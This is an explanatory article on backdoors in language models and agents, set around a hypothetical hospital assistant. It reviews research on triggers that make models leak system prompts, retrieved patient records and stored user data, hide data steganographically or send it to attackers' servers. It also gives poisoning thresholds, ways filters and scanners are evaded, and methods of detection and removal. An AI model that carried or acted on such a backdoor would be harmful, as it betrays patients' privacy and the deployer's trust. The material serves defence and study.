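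IT Business Net's *Pillar Security Discovers ‘BadEngram,’ Exposing Hidden Supply-Chain Risk in Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) is an announcement by Pillar Security that it and Fujitsu had planted a backdoor by changing only this component. The announcement names recent Qwen and DeepSeek models that use such memory. In the paper itself, Fogel and colleagues changed 0.019% of the parameters in one of these models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The trigger raised the share of harmful requests that the model carried out from 0.9% to 47.8% on one set of requests and from 0% to 64% on another. Without the trigger, the altered model answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, against 87 for the original.

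The backdoor removed refusals, and the researchers didn't test whether a similar one could disclose data. It is relevant here because they altered only the weights that control how the model uses the table, so a deployer who compared the table and the main part of the model with the originals would have found no difference. Checking every file against a list signed by the publisher would reveal the change, unless the backdoor was already there when the publisher signed the list.

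### What review, standard software and isolation can remove

A deployer can review the supplied code, replace it with a standard implementation from a widely used library, or run the model in an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. The table shows what each measure should achieve, based on how the attacks work.

| Problem | Code review | Standard implementation | Isolated execution |
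|---|---|---|---|
| Model code that attacks the computer | Can find it | Removes it | Limits the damage |
| Model code that makes the model memorise secrets | May find it, if thorough | Removes it | Doesn't stop it |
| Malicious add-on to the training software | May find it, if thorough | Doesn't remove it | Doesn't stop it |
| Graph that passes data between users | Impractical by hand | Removes it, if the deployer rebuilds the graph | Helps only if users don't share a batch |
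| Accidental leak through rounding | Easy to miss | May have the same fault | Helps only if users don't share a batch |
| Backdoor in the weights, such as BadEngram | Can't find it | Doesn't remove it | Doesn't remove it |

A standard implementation offers the hospital the most protection for the least work. The hospital could choose a model whose design the library already supports, take only the weights, and require a file format that can't contain code. Files in some older formats can run a program when opened. The hospital might have to wait some months for the library to support the newest designs, and it would still be trusting the library's developers, though many more people read their code than read the files attached to one model.

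If the hospital needs a model that comes with its own code, someone has to read that code closely. Automated scanners are a poor substitute. Siddiq and colleagues used one that flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face models with custom code, but 78% of its warnings concerned a single low-risk programming habit. Several scanners that Hugging Face relies on mainly inspect the weight files, not the code beside them. The Nanjing researchers think a reviewer could find their attack by tracing where the training data goes, but that takes much more work than looking for suspicious commands.

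Isolation is still useful because it stops hostile code from reading other files on the hospital's computers, and network restrictions can stop the code from sending files elsewhere. Neither measure can stop the model from learning a secret and repeating it to a user. Processing each patient's request separately would prevent both deliberate and accidental leaks within a batch, but the hospital would need more hardware to serve the same number of patients.

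## Disclosing prompts, documents and stored user data during use

Replacing a supplier's code with a standard implementation does not remove a backdoor in the weights. Such a backdoor can make the model repeat fine-tuning records or disclose what the hospital's software puts in the context during use.

### Why text in the context is easier to disclose

A model can copy text that is in its context, but to repeat a memorised message it has to reconstruct it from weights that thousands of other messages have also changed, and it often makes mistakes. Models learn to copy well because ordinary work, such as quoting a document or correcting a paragraph, requires it, so a backdoor only has to change the circumstances in which they copy.

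The attacker therefore doesn't need to know anything about the data. A supplier who finishes a base model in January can obtain a note that a doctor writes in June if the note is in the context when the trigger appears. A model can copy a random string from its context, whereas the query-repeating attack recovered none of the random secrets planted in fine-tuning data.

The context limits the attacker because it holds little private data at a time. A single request might bring in only two or three patient records, whereas all 5,000 of the hospital's fine-tuning messages have influenced the weights.

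### System prompts the attacker never saw

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to reveal their system prompts, using the length of the input as the trigger instead of a special word or phrase. Nearly all language models process tokens in parallel, so they need extra information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". This information makes the model's calculations depend on the input's length, so training can tie a behaviour to that length.

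The team built its poisoned examples from ten common system prompts, paired with questions that made the input longer than a chosen threshold. It then gave the backdoored model realistic system prompts that had not appeared in training. Once the input was three tokens past the threshold, the model reproduced the new prompt exactly in every test. The success rate rose gradually, from 15% at four tokens below the threshold to 75% at one token above it. Whenever the model began to disclose a prompt, it disclosed the right one. It could also copy prompts made of random characters, though less accurately, so it must have learned a general rule for copying.

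A system prompt usually contains instructions, not patient records. The hospital's prompt might reveal how the assistant checks a caller's identity or which tools it can use, and that would help someone plan another attack. It could also contain a password if a developer carelessly put one there.

Later training weakened this backdoor but didn't remove it. Fine-tuning the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, lowered the attack success rate to about 40%, which would still be enough for an attacker who can keep asking. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model with no backdoor, so its accuracy didn't reveal the backdoor. The agent backdoor in the pretraining experiments survived later training much better.

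A trigger based on length can also activate without any action by the attacker, because conversations naturally grow. In another test, Wen and colleagues taught a model to write an instruction to email the conversation to an outside address. It did so correctly in 1 of 100 conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 24 of 32 that had reached 700. They checked only the first 30 tokens of each copied conversation, so the test doesn't show that the model could copy a long one in full. They describe the test as a proof of concept.

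Seven hundred tokens is only about 500 words, and one patient record could easily be longer. A backdoor with such a low threshold would probably activate during the hospital's trials. The attacker would have to guess a length that patients sometimes reach but testers rarely do, without knowing how much text the hospital adds to each request.

Screening the input for odd words is of little use here because the attack doesn't use any. The team tried such a filter on a related backdoor that made models misclassify news articles. With the filter at its most aggressive setting, the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time, and the small drop in success came from the filter making some inputs too short to trigger the backdoor. A tester who suspects a length trigger could ask the same question at several lengths and look for a sudden change in the answers.

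### Documents from the hospital's database

The retrieval database is a more valuable target than the system prompt. In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acted as a supplier who controls a model's training but knows nothing about the customer's documents or search software. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned three models of about 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families, on medical conversations, corporate emails or computer code. The search software supplied three documents with each query. When the trigger was present, the model was meant to disclose those documents instead of answering.

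The table shows the range of attack success rates across the three models. The middle column is for prompt injection, in which the attacker tells a clean model to disclose the documents.

| Documents | Clean model | Clean model told to disclose | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 0–1% | 3–10% | 91–100% |
| Corporate emails | 0% | 32–58% | 58–73% |
| Computer code | 40–44% | 52–67% | 86–88% |

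The backdoor made the most difference for medical conversations, where asking directly hardly ever worked. For emails, the gain was much smaller with some models. Clean models scored 40–44% on code, so the measure can count a normal answer as a leak, presumably because a correct answer to a coding question often resembles the code that the search found. The 86–88% in the last column should be compared with that baseline.

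Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the text overlap, measured with a score called ROUGE-L, exceeded 0.5. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. In its common form, the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2 × number of shared words in order ÷ (length of the document + length of the recovered text)

Suppose the record reads "Mrs Hale takes 40 mg of furosemide daily for heart failure", which is 11 words. If the attacker recovers "A patient takes 20 mg of furosemide daily for heart failure", the two texts share 8 words in order, and the score is 2 × 8 ÷ (11 + 11), or about 0.73. That counts as a success, although the name is missing and the dose is wrong. Recovering "Mrs Hale has heart failure" reveals her name and diagnosis but counts as a failure, because the score is 2 × 4 ÷ (11 + 5), or exactly 0.5.

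The average scores were 0.86 to 0.91 for the medical conversations, well above the threshold, but only 0.63 to 0.68 for the emails. The attacker therefore recovered most of a typical medical conversation but much less of a typical email.

Poisoned examples made up 40% of the fine-tuning data by default. A supplier or a contractor who prepares the whole dataset could arrange that, but someone who contributes a few examples to a public collection could not. When the share was varied for the Qwen model, most of the improvement in the attack came by 20% to 40%, and larger shares made the model worse at its ordinary work. Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters also disclosed the medical documents in 100% of tests, so the result doesn't depend on one model size, though the largest commercial models are many times bigger.

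Fine-tuning on clean data had little effect on the medical attack, which still succeeded 89% to 100% of the time. The email and code attacks succeeded 54% to 86% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

### When a filter compares replies with documents

A hospital might try to stop these leaks with software that compares each reply with the retrieved documents and blocks close matches. In the same study, such software stopped every attack that copied or paraphrased the documents openly. It had no effect on RAGLeak, because the backdoor disguised the text in a way the attacker could reverse. Two other defences lowered RAGLeak's success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

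The filter fails because it measures how similar two texts look, and a reply can look different from the original but still contain enough information for the attacker to recover it. A stricter filter would block more legitimate answers, since a useful reply about a patient's prescription has to repeat some of the record. A person reading the log would probably notice that a RAGLeak reply wasn't an ordinary answer, but nobody reads most of an assistant's replies.

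In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained models to take information from their context and hide it in natural-looking text. The models transmitted 32-bit secrets with 87% accuracy, and taking a majority vote over three replies raised this to more than 97%. People had trouble detecting the hidden information.

Thirty-two bits can hold some private facts but very little text. A bit is one choice between two options, so 32 bits can distinguish about 4.3 billion possibilities. That is enough for a nine-digit social security number, and whether a patient has HIV takes only one bit. Ordinary computer text uses eight bits per letter, so 32 bits hold four letters. A 200-word clinical note has about 1,200 characters, or 9,600 bits, and would take 300 replies to send at 32 bits per reply. Compression might reduce that to a hundred or so.

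The attacker in this scheme needs to see the model's replies but doesn't need to control its input. That would exclude most people outside the hospital, because the assistant's reply normally goes only to the patient. The method would suit someone who can see the replies but not the records, such as an employee of a company that handles the hospital's messages.

### A model that misjudges when to share

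Besides making a model copy records, a backdoor can impair its judgement about contextual privacy, meaning which information suits which situation. For example, a referral to a heart specialist should list the patient's heart medication but usually doesn't need to mention an abortion ten years earlier. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) showed that training can make this loss of judgement depend on a trigger.

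In the training examples, the assistant asked the user's permission before using personal information, unless the trigger was present, in which case it used any relevant information it could reach, without asking. The researchers then gave four models scenarios from PrivacyLens, a test in which a model with access to someone's details has to choose whether to share them. The models protected privacy as usual without the trigger but leaked more when it was present.

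A reviewer would struggle to find this backdoor in the training data, because the proactive examples showed an office assistant appropriately using its own user's files to do what the user had asked. The trained models also used files this way where it was inappropriate, such as when dealing with strangers. The study included five of OpenAI's commercial models as well as a Llama model, so the problem isn't confined to small models that anyone can download.

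The test measures choices in written scenarios, and nothing reaches an attacker automatically. At the hospital, somebody would still have to ask the careless assistant for information or receive a referral that contained too much. The disclosures would also look like ordinary bad judgement, so their cause would be hard to establish.

Goel and colleagues mostly studied models that nobody had attacked. Fine-tuning on the proactive examples with no trigger lowered accuracy on PrivacyLens by an average of 70% relative to the original models. Fine-tuning on examples of the assistant that asked permission lowered it by less than 1.5%. Among the real datasets, emotionally supportive conversations reduced accuracy by 20% to 24% and customer-support conversations by 17% to 19%, while maths problems made almost no difference. The models' scores on tests of general safety and common sense hardly changed.

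The hospital's 5,000 messages show clinic staff trying to help worried patients, so they probably resemble the first two collections more than the maths problems. Fine-tuning on them could make the assistant more likely to disclose private information, even if the data and the base model are clean. The hospital would have to test for this specifically, before and after fine-tuning. The researchers also found that removing the most damaging 10% of the supportive conversations cut one model's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%.

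### Stored user data and an open connection

Back-Reveal, the attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, needs an agent that has permission to read stored information about the user and to contact any outside address. The supplier's server receives nothing if the agent can't send data out, and an agent with no stored data to read can reveal only what is already in the conversation.

Both permissions are common because they are useful. An assistant is more helpful if it remembers a patient's allergies, and many agents need to search the web. Whether the attack could work at the hospital depends on whether the agent's tools accept any address or only those of approved specialists.

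The team trained the backdoor to respond to combinations of one to five ordinary words from one of three fields, including care for people with Alzheimer's disease. For each model and trigger, the team tested 1,000 queries containing the trigger, using invented user data. They counted the backdoor as activated when the agent looked up the stored data and then called the attacker's server.

| Words in the trigger | Activation on triggered queries | False activation on general queries |
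|---|---|---|
| One | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| Two | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Three | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Five | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

Longer triggers were more reliable and went off less often by accident. However, the low false-activation rates were measured on general questions about many subjects. A service for carers would receive far more messages containing the trigger words, and each of those would count as a proper activation. If the hospital gets 10,000 ordinary messages a month and 1% of them happen to contain a two-word trigger, an agent with a 96% activation rate would try to send out the data of about 96 patients.

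The researchers also estimated how much an attacker could learn over the course of a conversation. If the user always cooperated, the attacker would obtain about 7.8 of 10 personal details within five turns. If each turn had only a 50% chance of continuing the conversation in a way that suited the attack, the figure would fall to about 2.6. The researchers calculated both figures from the success rates of separate steps instead of measuring them in real conversations, and they call the higher one an upper bound.

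Two commercial-style filters failed to stop the attack, mainly because they looked for malicious instructions in incoming documents, while the theft happens in the outgoing request. The final reply also shows no sign of the theft, because the agent still answers the user's question.

### Backdoors planted while an agent is learning

The supplier in Back-Reveal controlled the whole training process, but an attacker may need much less control. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to plant a backdoor that leaks a user's confidential information. The attacker could contribute poisoned training examples, supply a poisoned base model, or tamper with the websites and tools that a developer uses to collect examples. The researchers tried all three on a shop's customer service agent and a web-browsing agent.

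An agent's training example is a record of a task, listing what the agent saw and did at each step. In a poisoned record, the agent sees the trigger in a web page or a tool's output, sends the user's information to the attacker, and then continues the task. Among the shop agent's roughly 4,000 training examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 caused leaks in 1% of tests, and 100 caused leaks in 97%. The web agent, trained on about 45,000 examples, leaked only when at least 225 were poisoned, and leaked 99% of the time with 454.

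These thresholds are low enough for one dishonest contributor to reach. A developer who first trains on a sample of the data might find nothing wrong because the sample contains too few poisoned examples to plant the backdoor, and then unknowingly plant it by training on the full set.

The backdoor was hard to remove. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on thousands of clean examples, but the shop agent still leaked data in more than 90% of tests and the web agent in all of them. They also used reinforcement learning to reward a more lightly poisoned shop agent for completing its tasks. Its task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but its attack success rate stayed at nearly 100%. An agent that steals data and then completes the task earns the full reward, so this training did not penalize the theft.

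An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the training data by tampering with the places where developers collect examples. Many developers train an agent by distillation, using a stronger model's records of completed tasks. The attacker hides instructions in a page that the stronger model will visit. If the model follows them, a record of the theft enters the dataset as part of a successful task. The same could happen to the hospital if it collected examples from an agent that read incoming letters, since anyone who writes to the hospital could supply the instructions.

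After this training, the shop agent leaked in 100% of tests and the web agent in 92% when they met the same instructions again. The hidden instructions also worked on some untrained agents, but much less often, at 17% and 41%. This attack therefore made the agents far more likely to obey a particular prompt injection, whereas the attack with contributed examples gave them a trigger that was meaningless in itself.

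Automated screening of the training data didn't solve the problem. None of four screening programs caught more than 8% of the directly contributed poisoned records, and the one that caught the most also flagged about half of the harmless shop records. One program caught 69% of the poisoned records from tampered websites, with no false alarms, but those it missed were more than enough to plant a backdoor. Sending a customer's details through a tool is often a legitimate part of the job, so a filter can recognise a theft only if it has information about what the user asked for and who should receive the data.

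### Newer coding agents

Two Microsoft studies from November 2026 concern agents that write and run software. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and models can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. In *Kerkoporta*, a joint study with Northeastern University, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how well a backdoor works in recent Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they act. One of the attacks made the agent set up a lasting leak that would also send the user's later commands to the attacker.

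The data-stealing backdoor needed much more poisoned data than *Malice in Agentland* would suggest. With at most one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training but never on five unfamiliar software projects. With one for every four, it worked on the unfamiliar projects 33% of the time in the smaller model and 58% in the larger. With one for every two, the rates were 95% and 84%. The studies' results may differ partly because the shop agent trained on 100 poisoned examples was tested on new tasks in the same kind of shop. An attacker who doesn't know how a customer will use an agent would probably need the larger amounts, which a supplier could more easily provide than an occasional contributor.

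Syros and colleagues found that planting the backdoor made the models worse at programming, but brief reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks recovered most or all of the lost ability. After this training, the attack success rate in the smaller model rose slightly, to 96.2%. The backdoor also worked in agent software it had not been trained for, though less reliably. In the least favourable case, the success rate in the smaller model fell from 97% to 37%. A supplier therefore needn't know exactly which software a customer will use.

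An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without retraining the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small units that make up the network.

The coding backdoor worked on unfamiliar projects only if the poisoned examples also taught the model to mention the trigger in its written reasoning. Without that, the success rate fell from 95% to 1% in the smaller model and from 84% to zero in the larger one. A hospital that kept its agent's reasoning and tool calls might therefore find evidence of such a backdoor in them, but the agent's final message to the user would mention only the completed task.

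## Detecting a backdoored model before it is used

An agent's logs can reveal a backdoor only after it has activated, when a patient's record may already have leaked from the hospital. Inspecting the model before deployment could prevent this, but the available methods depend on what the inspector has access to.

An inspector who has the model's weights can measure what happens inside it. A customer of a closed model sees only its outputs, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Inspectors rarely have the poisoned training data. A clean reference model, usually the suspect model's base model, helps because it's easier to find a difference between two models than a fault in one. An inspector who knows which behaviour to look for can test for it directly.

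A hospital that downloads a stranger's medical version of a well-known model has the weights and can probably get the original to compare it with. But if the backdoor was introduced during the original developer's pretraining, both models contain it, and comparing them may not reveal it.

### Searching for the trigger

An inspector who knows which behaviour to look for can try many possible triggers and see which ones produce it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to measure how well this works. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer in a negative tone or disparage a particular person. The inspector had the models' weights, but no training data or clean reference model.

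The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list, so their result shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, not that an inspector would think to try it. An inspector could test the whole vocabulary for single-token triggers, since 24,000 candidates need only 3.6 million test prompts. But the same tokens form 576 million two-token sequences, which would need about 86 billion prompts.

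The researchers also tried searches that start with an arbitrary string and repeatedly change it to make the behaviour more likely. These searches found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. General jailbreaks also caused problems for the token list. In one model, 97% of random tokens already made it label harmful messages as safe, so the trigger's first place on the list was uninformative.

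Hughes and colleagues filtered out most of these false candidates by measuring how strongly the model's normal behaviour, such as refusal, responded to small joint changes in the input and the weights. They divided the value with the candidate present by the value without it. Nearly all the planted triggers gave a ratio of 0.8 or less, apparently because they bypass the normal mechanism, while most jailbreak-like tokens gave higher ratios.

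Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to list. Qin, Hua and colleagues could work out such triggers from the behaviour alone for toy backdoors, but not in more realistic settings. But these triggers can be imprecise, which helps the inspector. One of the *ToxScreen* backdoors, trained on phrases for one American politician, also responded to the names of others, up to 97% of the time.

### Drawing out memorised poison

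A backdoored model may have memorised the examples that planted its backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that uses such memorisation to detect backdoors. The scanner needs the model's weights but no clean reference.

The scanner first gives the model almost no input and collects the text it produces under 510 different settings. In the team's tests, this text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones and often included the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the text, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA.

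Next, the scanner places each recurring string before a few ordinary questions and measures how the model responds. If the string is a trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the question, make an unusually certain next-token prediction, and give its normal answer a low probability. The scanner keeps the ten strings with the strongest combination of these signs.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten strings to the start of 24 unrelated questions and compares the replies. Unrelated questions normally get different answers, so the scanner flags the model if a string makes the replies nearly identical.

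The detection method found 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it ranked part of the planted reply above the trigger, and in the other two it lost the trigger while looking for recurring strings. It doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

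All 41 models had the same trigger and the same planted reply. The team trained 39 of them, using fine-tuning data in which half the examples were poisoned. The 87.8% figure therefore comes from many versions of one heavily trained backdoor. A model trained on far fewer poisoned examples may not have memorised them as well.

The team also tested the scanner on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, and it found five. In this test, the researchers replaced the final comparison with a program that looks for security flaws, so the inspector had to know what kind of harm to expect. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss other types of backdoor, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

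In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the scanner on models from outside the original study. The scanner flagged two of the four models with explicit triggers, but none of the 18 in which a whole task, such as writing verse, activated the hidden behaviour, because those models had no trigger phrase to find.

### Comparing a model's outputs with its base model

Sun and colleagues designed a method for detecting these task-activated backdoors, which insert a name or sentence chosen by the attacker into the model's replies. The method requires the outputs of the suspect model and its base model, but not their weights.

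The first stage gives both models the same text from 141 tasks and compares their predictions for each next token. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference is:

difference = ½ × KL(p, m) + ½ × KL(q, m)

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is 0 when the models agree exactly. Harmless fine-tuning also changes predictions, so a large difference isn't enough to flag a model. The second stage takes the three tasks with the largest differences, collects 90 replies per task from each model, and looks for a string that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's replies and none of the base model's.

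The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 Llama models. Many of the planted backdoors barely worked, so this figure understates the method's usefulness. Among the 53 models that produced the attacker's text at least 60% of the time, it identified the poisoned task in 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, which had picked up the phrase "make sure" from its ordinary training data.

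The inspector's list has to include the poisoned task. When the researchers removed that task, the method missed 100 of the 108 poisoned models. An attacker who rotated between five names for the same target also escaped detection, because no single name appeared often enough. The method's modest requirements help a hospital that uses a closed model, since the first stage worked about as well with only the five most likely tokens at each position, which many services reveal.

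### Comparing internal activity

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares the internal activity of a suspect model with that of a clean one, since the two can differ internally even when they give the same answer. The method first trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The method then runs both models on new prompts and adds up the differences in their internal activity across all layers. A large total suggests that the suspect is doing something the clean model never learned to imitate.

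The researchers tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Triggered prompts stood out in all eight, and so did some prompts that only resembled the trigger. One backdoor, for example, made the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. When the researchers ranked 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter came first even though its prompts lacked the obsessive tone, so an inspector could use the ranking to decide where to look next.

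The method always produces a ranking, even for a clean model, so somebody has to investigate the top entries. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. A meaningless trigger string has no related topics, so ordinary test prompts would probably give no clue to it.

Haselhorst and colleagues then acted as an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to stay close to a clean one. In one setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st, but the backdoor worked on only 48% of triggered prompts and also activated on 8% of prompts that shouldn't have triggered it. They conclude that evasion weakens the backdoor, but a 48% success rate would be enough for an attacker who can query the hospital's assistant repeatedly, and an inspector who read only the top ten groups would miss the Harry Potter group.

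Hughes and colleagues tried similar concealment. It mostly ruined the backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, but the negative-tone backdoors still worked about 68% of the time on average in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the concealment destroyed the backdoor and much of the model's general ability.

A simpler approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the internal activity that accompanies bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC above 99%, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. But a probe can detect this activity only when the trigger is in the input, so it is better suited to monitoring live use than to inspecting a model beforehand.

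### Reading the weights

Khilar looked for the trigger of the capital-cities backdoor without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores say little about a backdoor, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each score with those from at least five clean fine-tunes:

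z = (token's score in the suspect − its average in clean models) ÷ its standard deviation in clean models

Suppose one token scores 8 in the suspect model and averages 7.5 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 1. Its z-score is 0.5, which is unremarkable. Another token scores 5 in the suspect model but averages 2 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z-score is 6. The second token is the better candidate despite its lower raw score.

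The method's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, tested in two models with fewer than half a billion parameters. Khilar then tried to defeat the method by keeping the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and disguising those layers, and it recovered the trigger in 0 of 16 cases. It also failed in both cases where Khilar trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, and the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of those models, so a longer list of candidates might have caught it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

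It is also unclear whether the method would work on commercial models. Khilar cites a different detector based on model weights that perfectly separated poisoned from clean models with 1.5 billion parameters, but scored only 0.65 on models with 7 billion. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The table shows what an inspector needs for each method. The last column is inferred from how the methods work.

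| Method | Weights | Clean model | Knowledge of the behaviour | Could it find a backdoor already in the base model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a list of tokens | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Yes |
| Microsoft's scanner | Needed | Not needed | Needed for the final check, unless the reply is fixed | Yes |
| *Localize-and-Detect* | Not needed | The base model | A list of likely tasks | No |
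| Matching internal activity | Needed | Any suitable clean model | Not needed | Yes, if the clean model has a different origin |
| Khilar's weight reading | Needed | The base model and at least five clean fine-tunes | Not needed | No |

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a public library holds 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors. A scanner detects 87.8% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag about 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only about 8% of the models it flagged would have backdoors.

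Before the scan, a model that a hospital chooses from this library has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor. That chance rises to about 1 in 12 after an alarm and falls to about 1 in 8,000 after a clean result. These figures apply only if the backdoors in the library resemble those used to test the scanner.

The 1% false positive rate is an assumption. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish such a low rate. A scanner with a true rate of 21% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05), so the 95% upper confidence limit is about 21%. At that rate, the library's owner would have about 2,000 false alarms to investigate. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would have needed to test 299 clean models without a false alarm.

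A false alarm does less harm if the scanner also reports a suspected trigger, as Microsoft's does, because a person can then test that trigger on the model. If the scanner only flagged the model as backdoored, the hospital would have to choose between a long investigation and discarding a model that is probably clean.

### Whether the tests cover disclosure

None of these studies tested a backdoor that discloses private data. This gap matters most for methods that look for repeated output, because the output of such a backdoor changes with the data it discloses.

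Microsoft's scanner could find the right trigger and still fail to flag a model backdoored to disclose private information. If the trigger makes the model copy its context, the 24 test questions would produce 24 different copies, and the final comparison would show nothing unusual. *Localize-and-Detect* has a similar weakness, since two patients' records may share little distinctive text. An agent that always sends stolen data to the same server would be easier to catch, because the server's address would recur.

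An inspector could change the final check to test for disclosure by putting an invented patient record in the context, adding each suspected trigger in turn, and counting how often the invented details appear in the reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could design checks for different behaviours, but didn't test one for disclosure themselves. This check would miss replies that disguise the record, as RAGLeak's did. To test an agent, the inspector would also need to supply the tools and examine every outgoing request.

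A backdoor that makes a base model repeat fine-tuning queries is also hard to detect when the hospital buys the model, because the model has not yet been fine-tuned on the hospital's messages and has none to disclose. Testing it with plain-language requests reveals little if the trigger is meaningless.

Methods that examine internal activity or weights don't depend on what the model discloses, so they may transfer better, but they still depend on the kind of trigger. A backdoor that activates when a conversation reaches a certain length has no trigger token for Khilar's method to rank, and short test prompts would never activate it.

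The hospital should also repeat the inspection after its own fine-tuning. In the pretraining experiments, clean fine-tuning made the agent backdoor take effect much more often, so a backdoor that is hard to detect in the base model may be easier to detect afterward.

### Removing a backdoor

A hospital that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model can switch to another one, but a provider that has spent millions on training a model has more reason to try to repair it.

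In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) train a suspect model on extra, harmless data and then make it forget that data. They found that the forgetting also disrupts existing backdoors. Afterward, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs was about 99%. Ordinary methods of forgetting also damaged the model's watermark, a hidden signature that lets its owner prove where it came from, so they developed a gentler method.

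*BackFlush* checks whether a model needs cleaning by testing it on a new, artificial backdoor. A model that already has a backdoor should make fewer errors at the start of this test than a clean one, because it has already learned to link triggers to harmful outputs. The researchers criticise earlier defences for relying on a clean reference model, but their own detection step also needs one. Their examples of planted outputs are hate speech and false news, not private records.

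Pruning, which removes parts of the network, has had mixed results. When Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, the success rate of their harmful-request backdoors fell from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For negative-tone backdoors, pruning reduced general ability about as much as it reduced the backdoor. Removing 90% of the network reduced the models' knowledge test scores to chance level, but the models responded negatively more often.

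Locating a backdoor's traces doesn't necessarily show what to remove. Khilar restored the original value of every weight that the detection method had read, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A narrower edit based on the recovered trigger token did remove it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some internal features detected a trigger almost perfectly without controlling the behaviour, but switching off certain other features suppressed the behaviour.

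Some results on removing backdoors without knowing the trigger are encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites improved removal with targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to resist it.

The provider then has to check that the repair worked. Researchers can measure a 1% success rate because they planted the trigger, but a provider that never found the trigger can't run the same test. A provider that did find it should still test other words, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor. Removing a disclosure backdoor may be even harder, because a repair that weakened copying in general would make the hospital's assistant less useful.

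### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

Better scanners may not solve the whole problem. As Khilar explains, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can give certain simple networks backdoors that no inspector can detect in a practical amount of time, even with all the weights. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, including one related to modern cryptography, have no efficient solution.

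The theorem covers particular kinds of two-layer network, which are far simpler than a language model. Choudhary and colleagues later extended the idea to trained image models. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that some deeper networks can hide a backdoor even from an inspector with unlimited computing power. None of these results covers the language models that a hospital would use, but they show that access to the weights is not always enough to find a backdoor.

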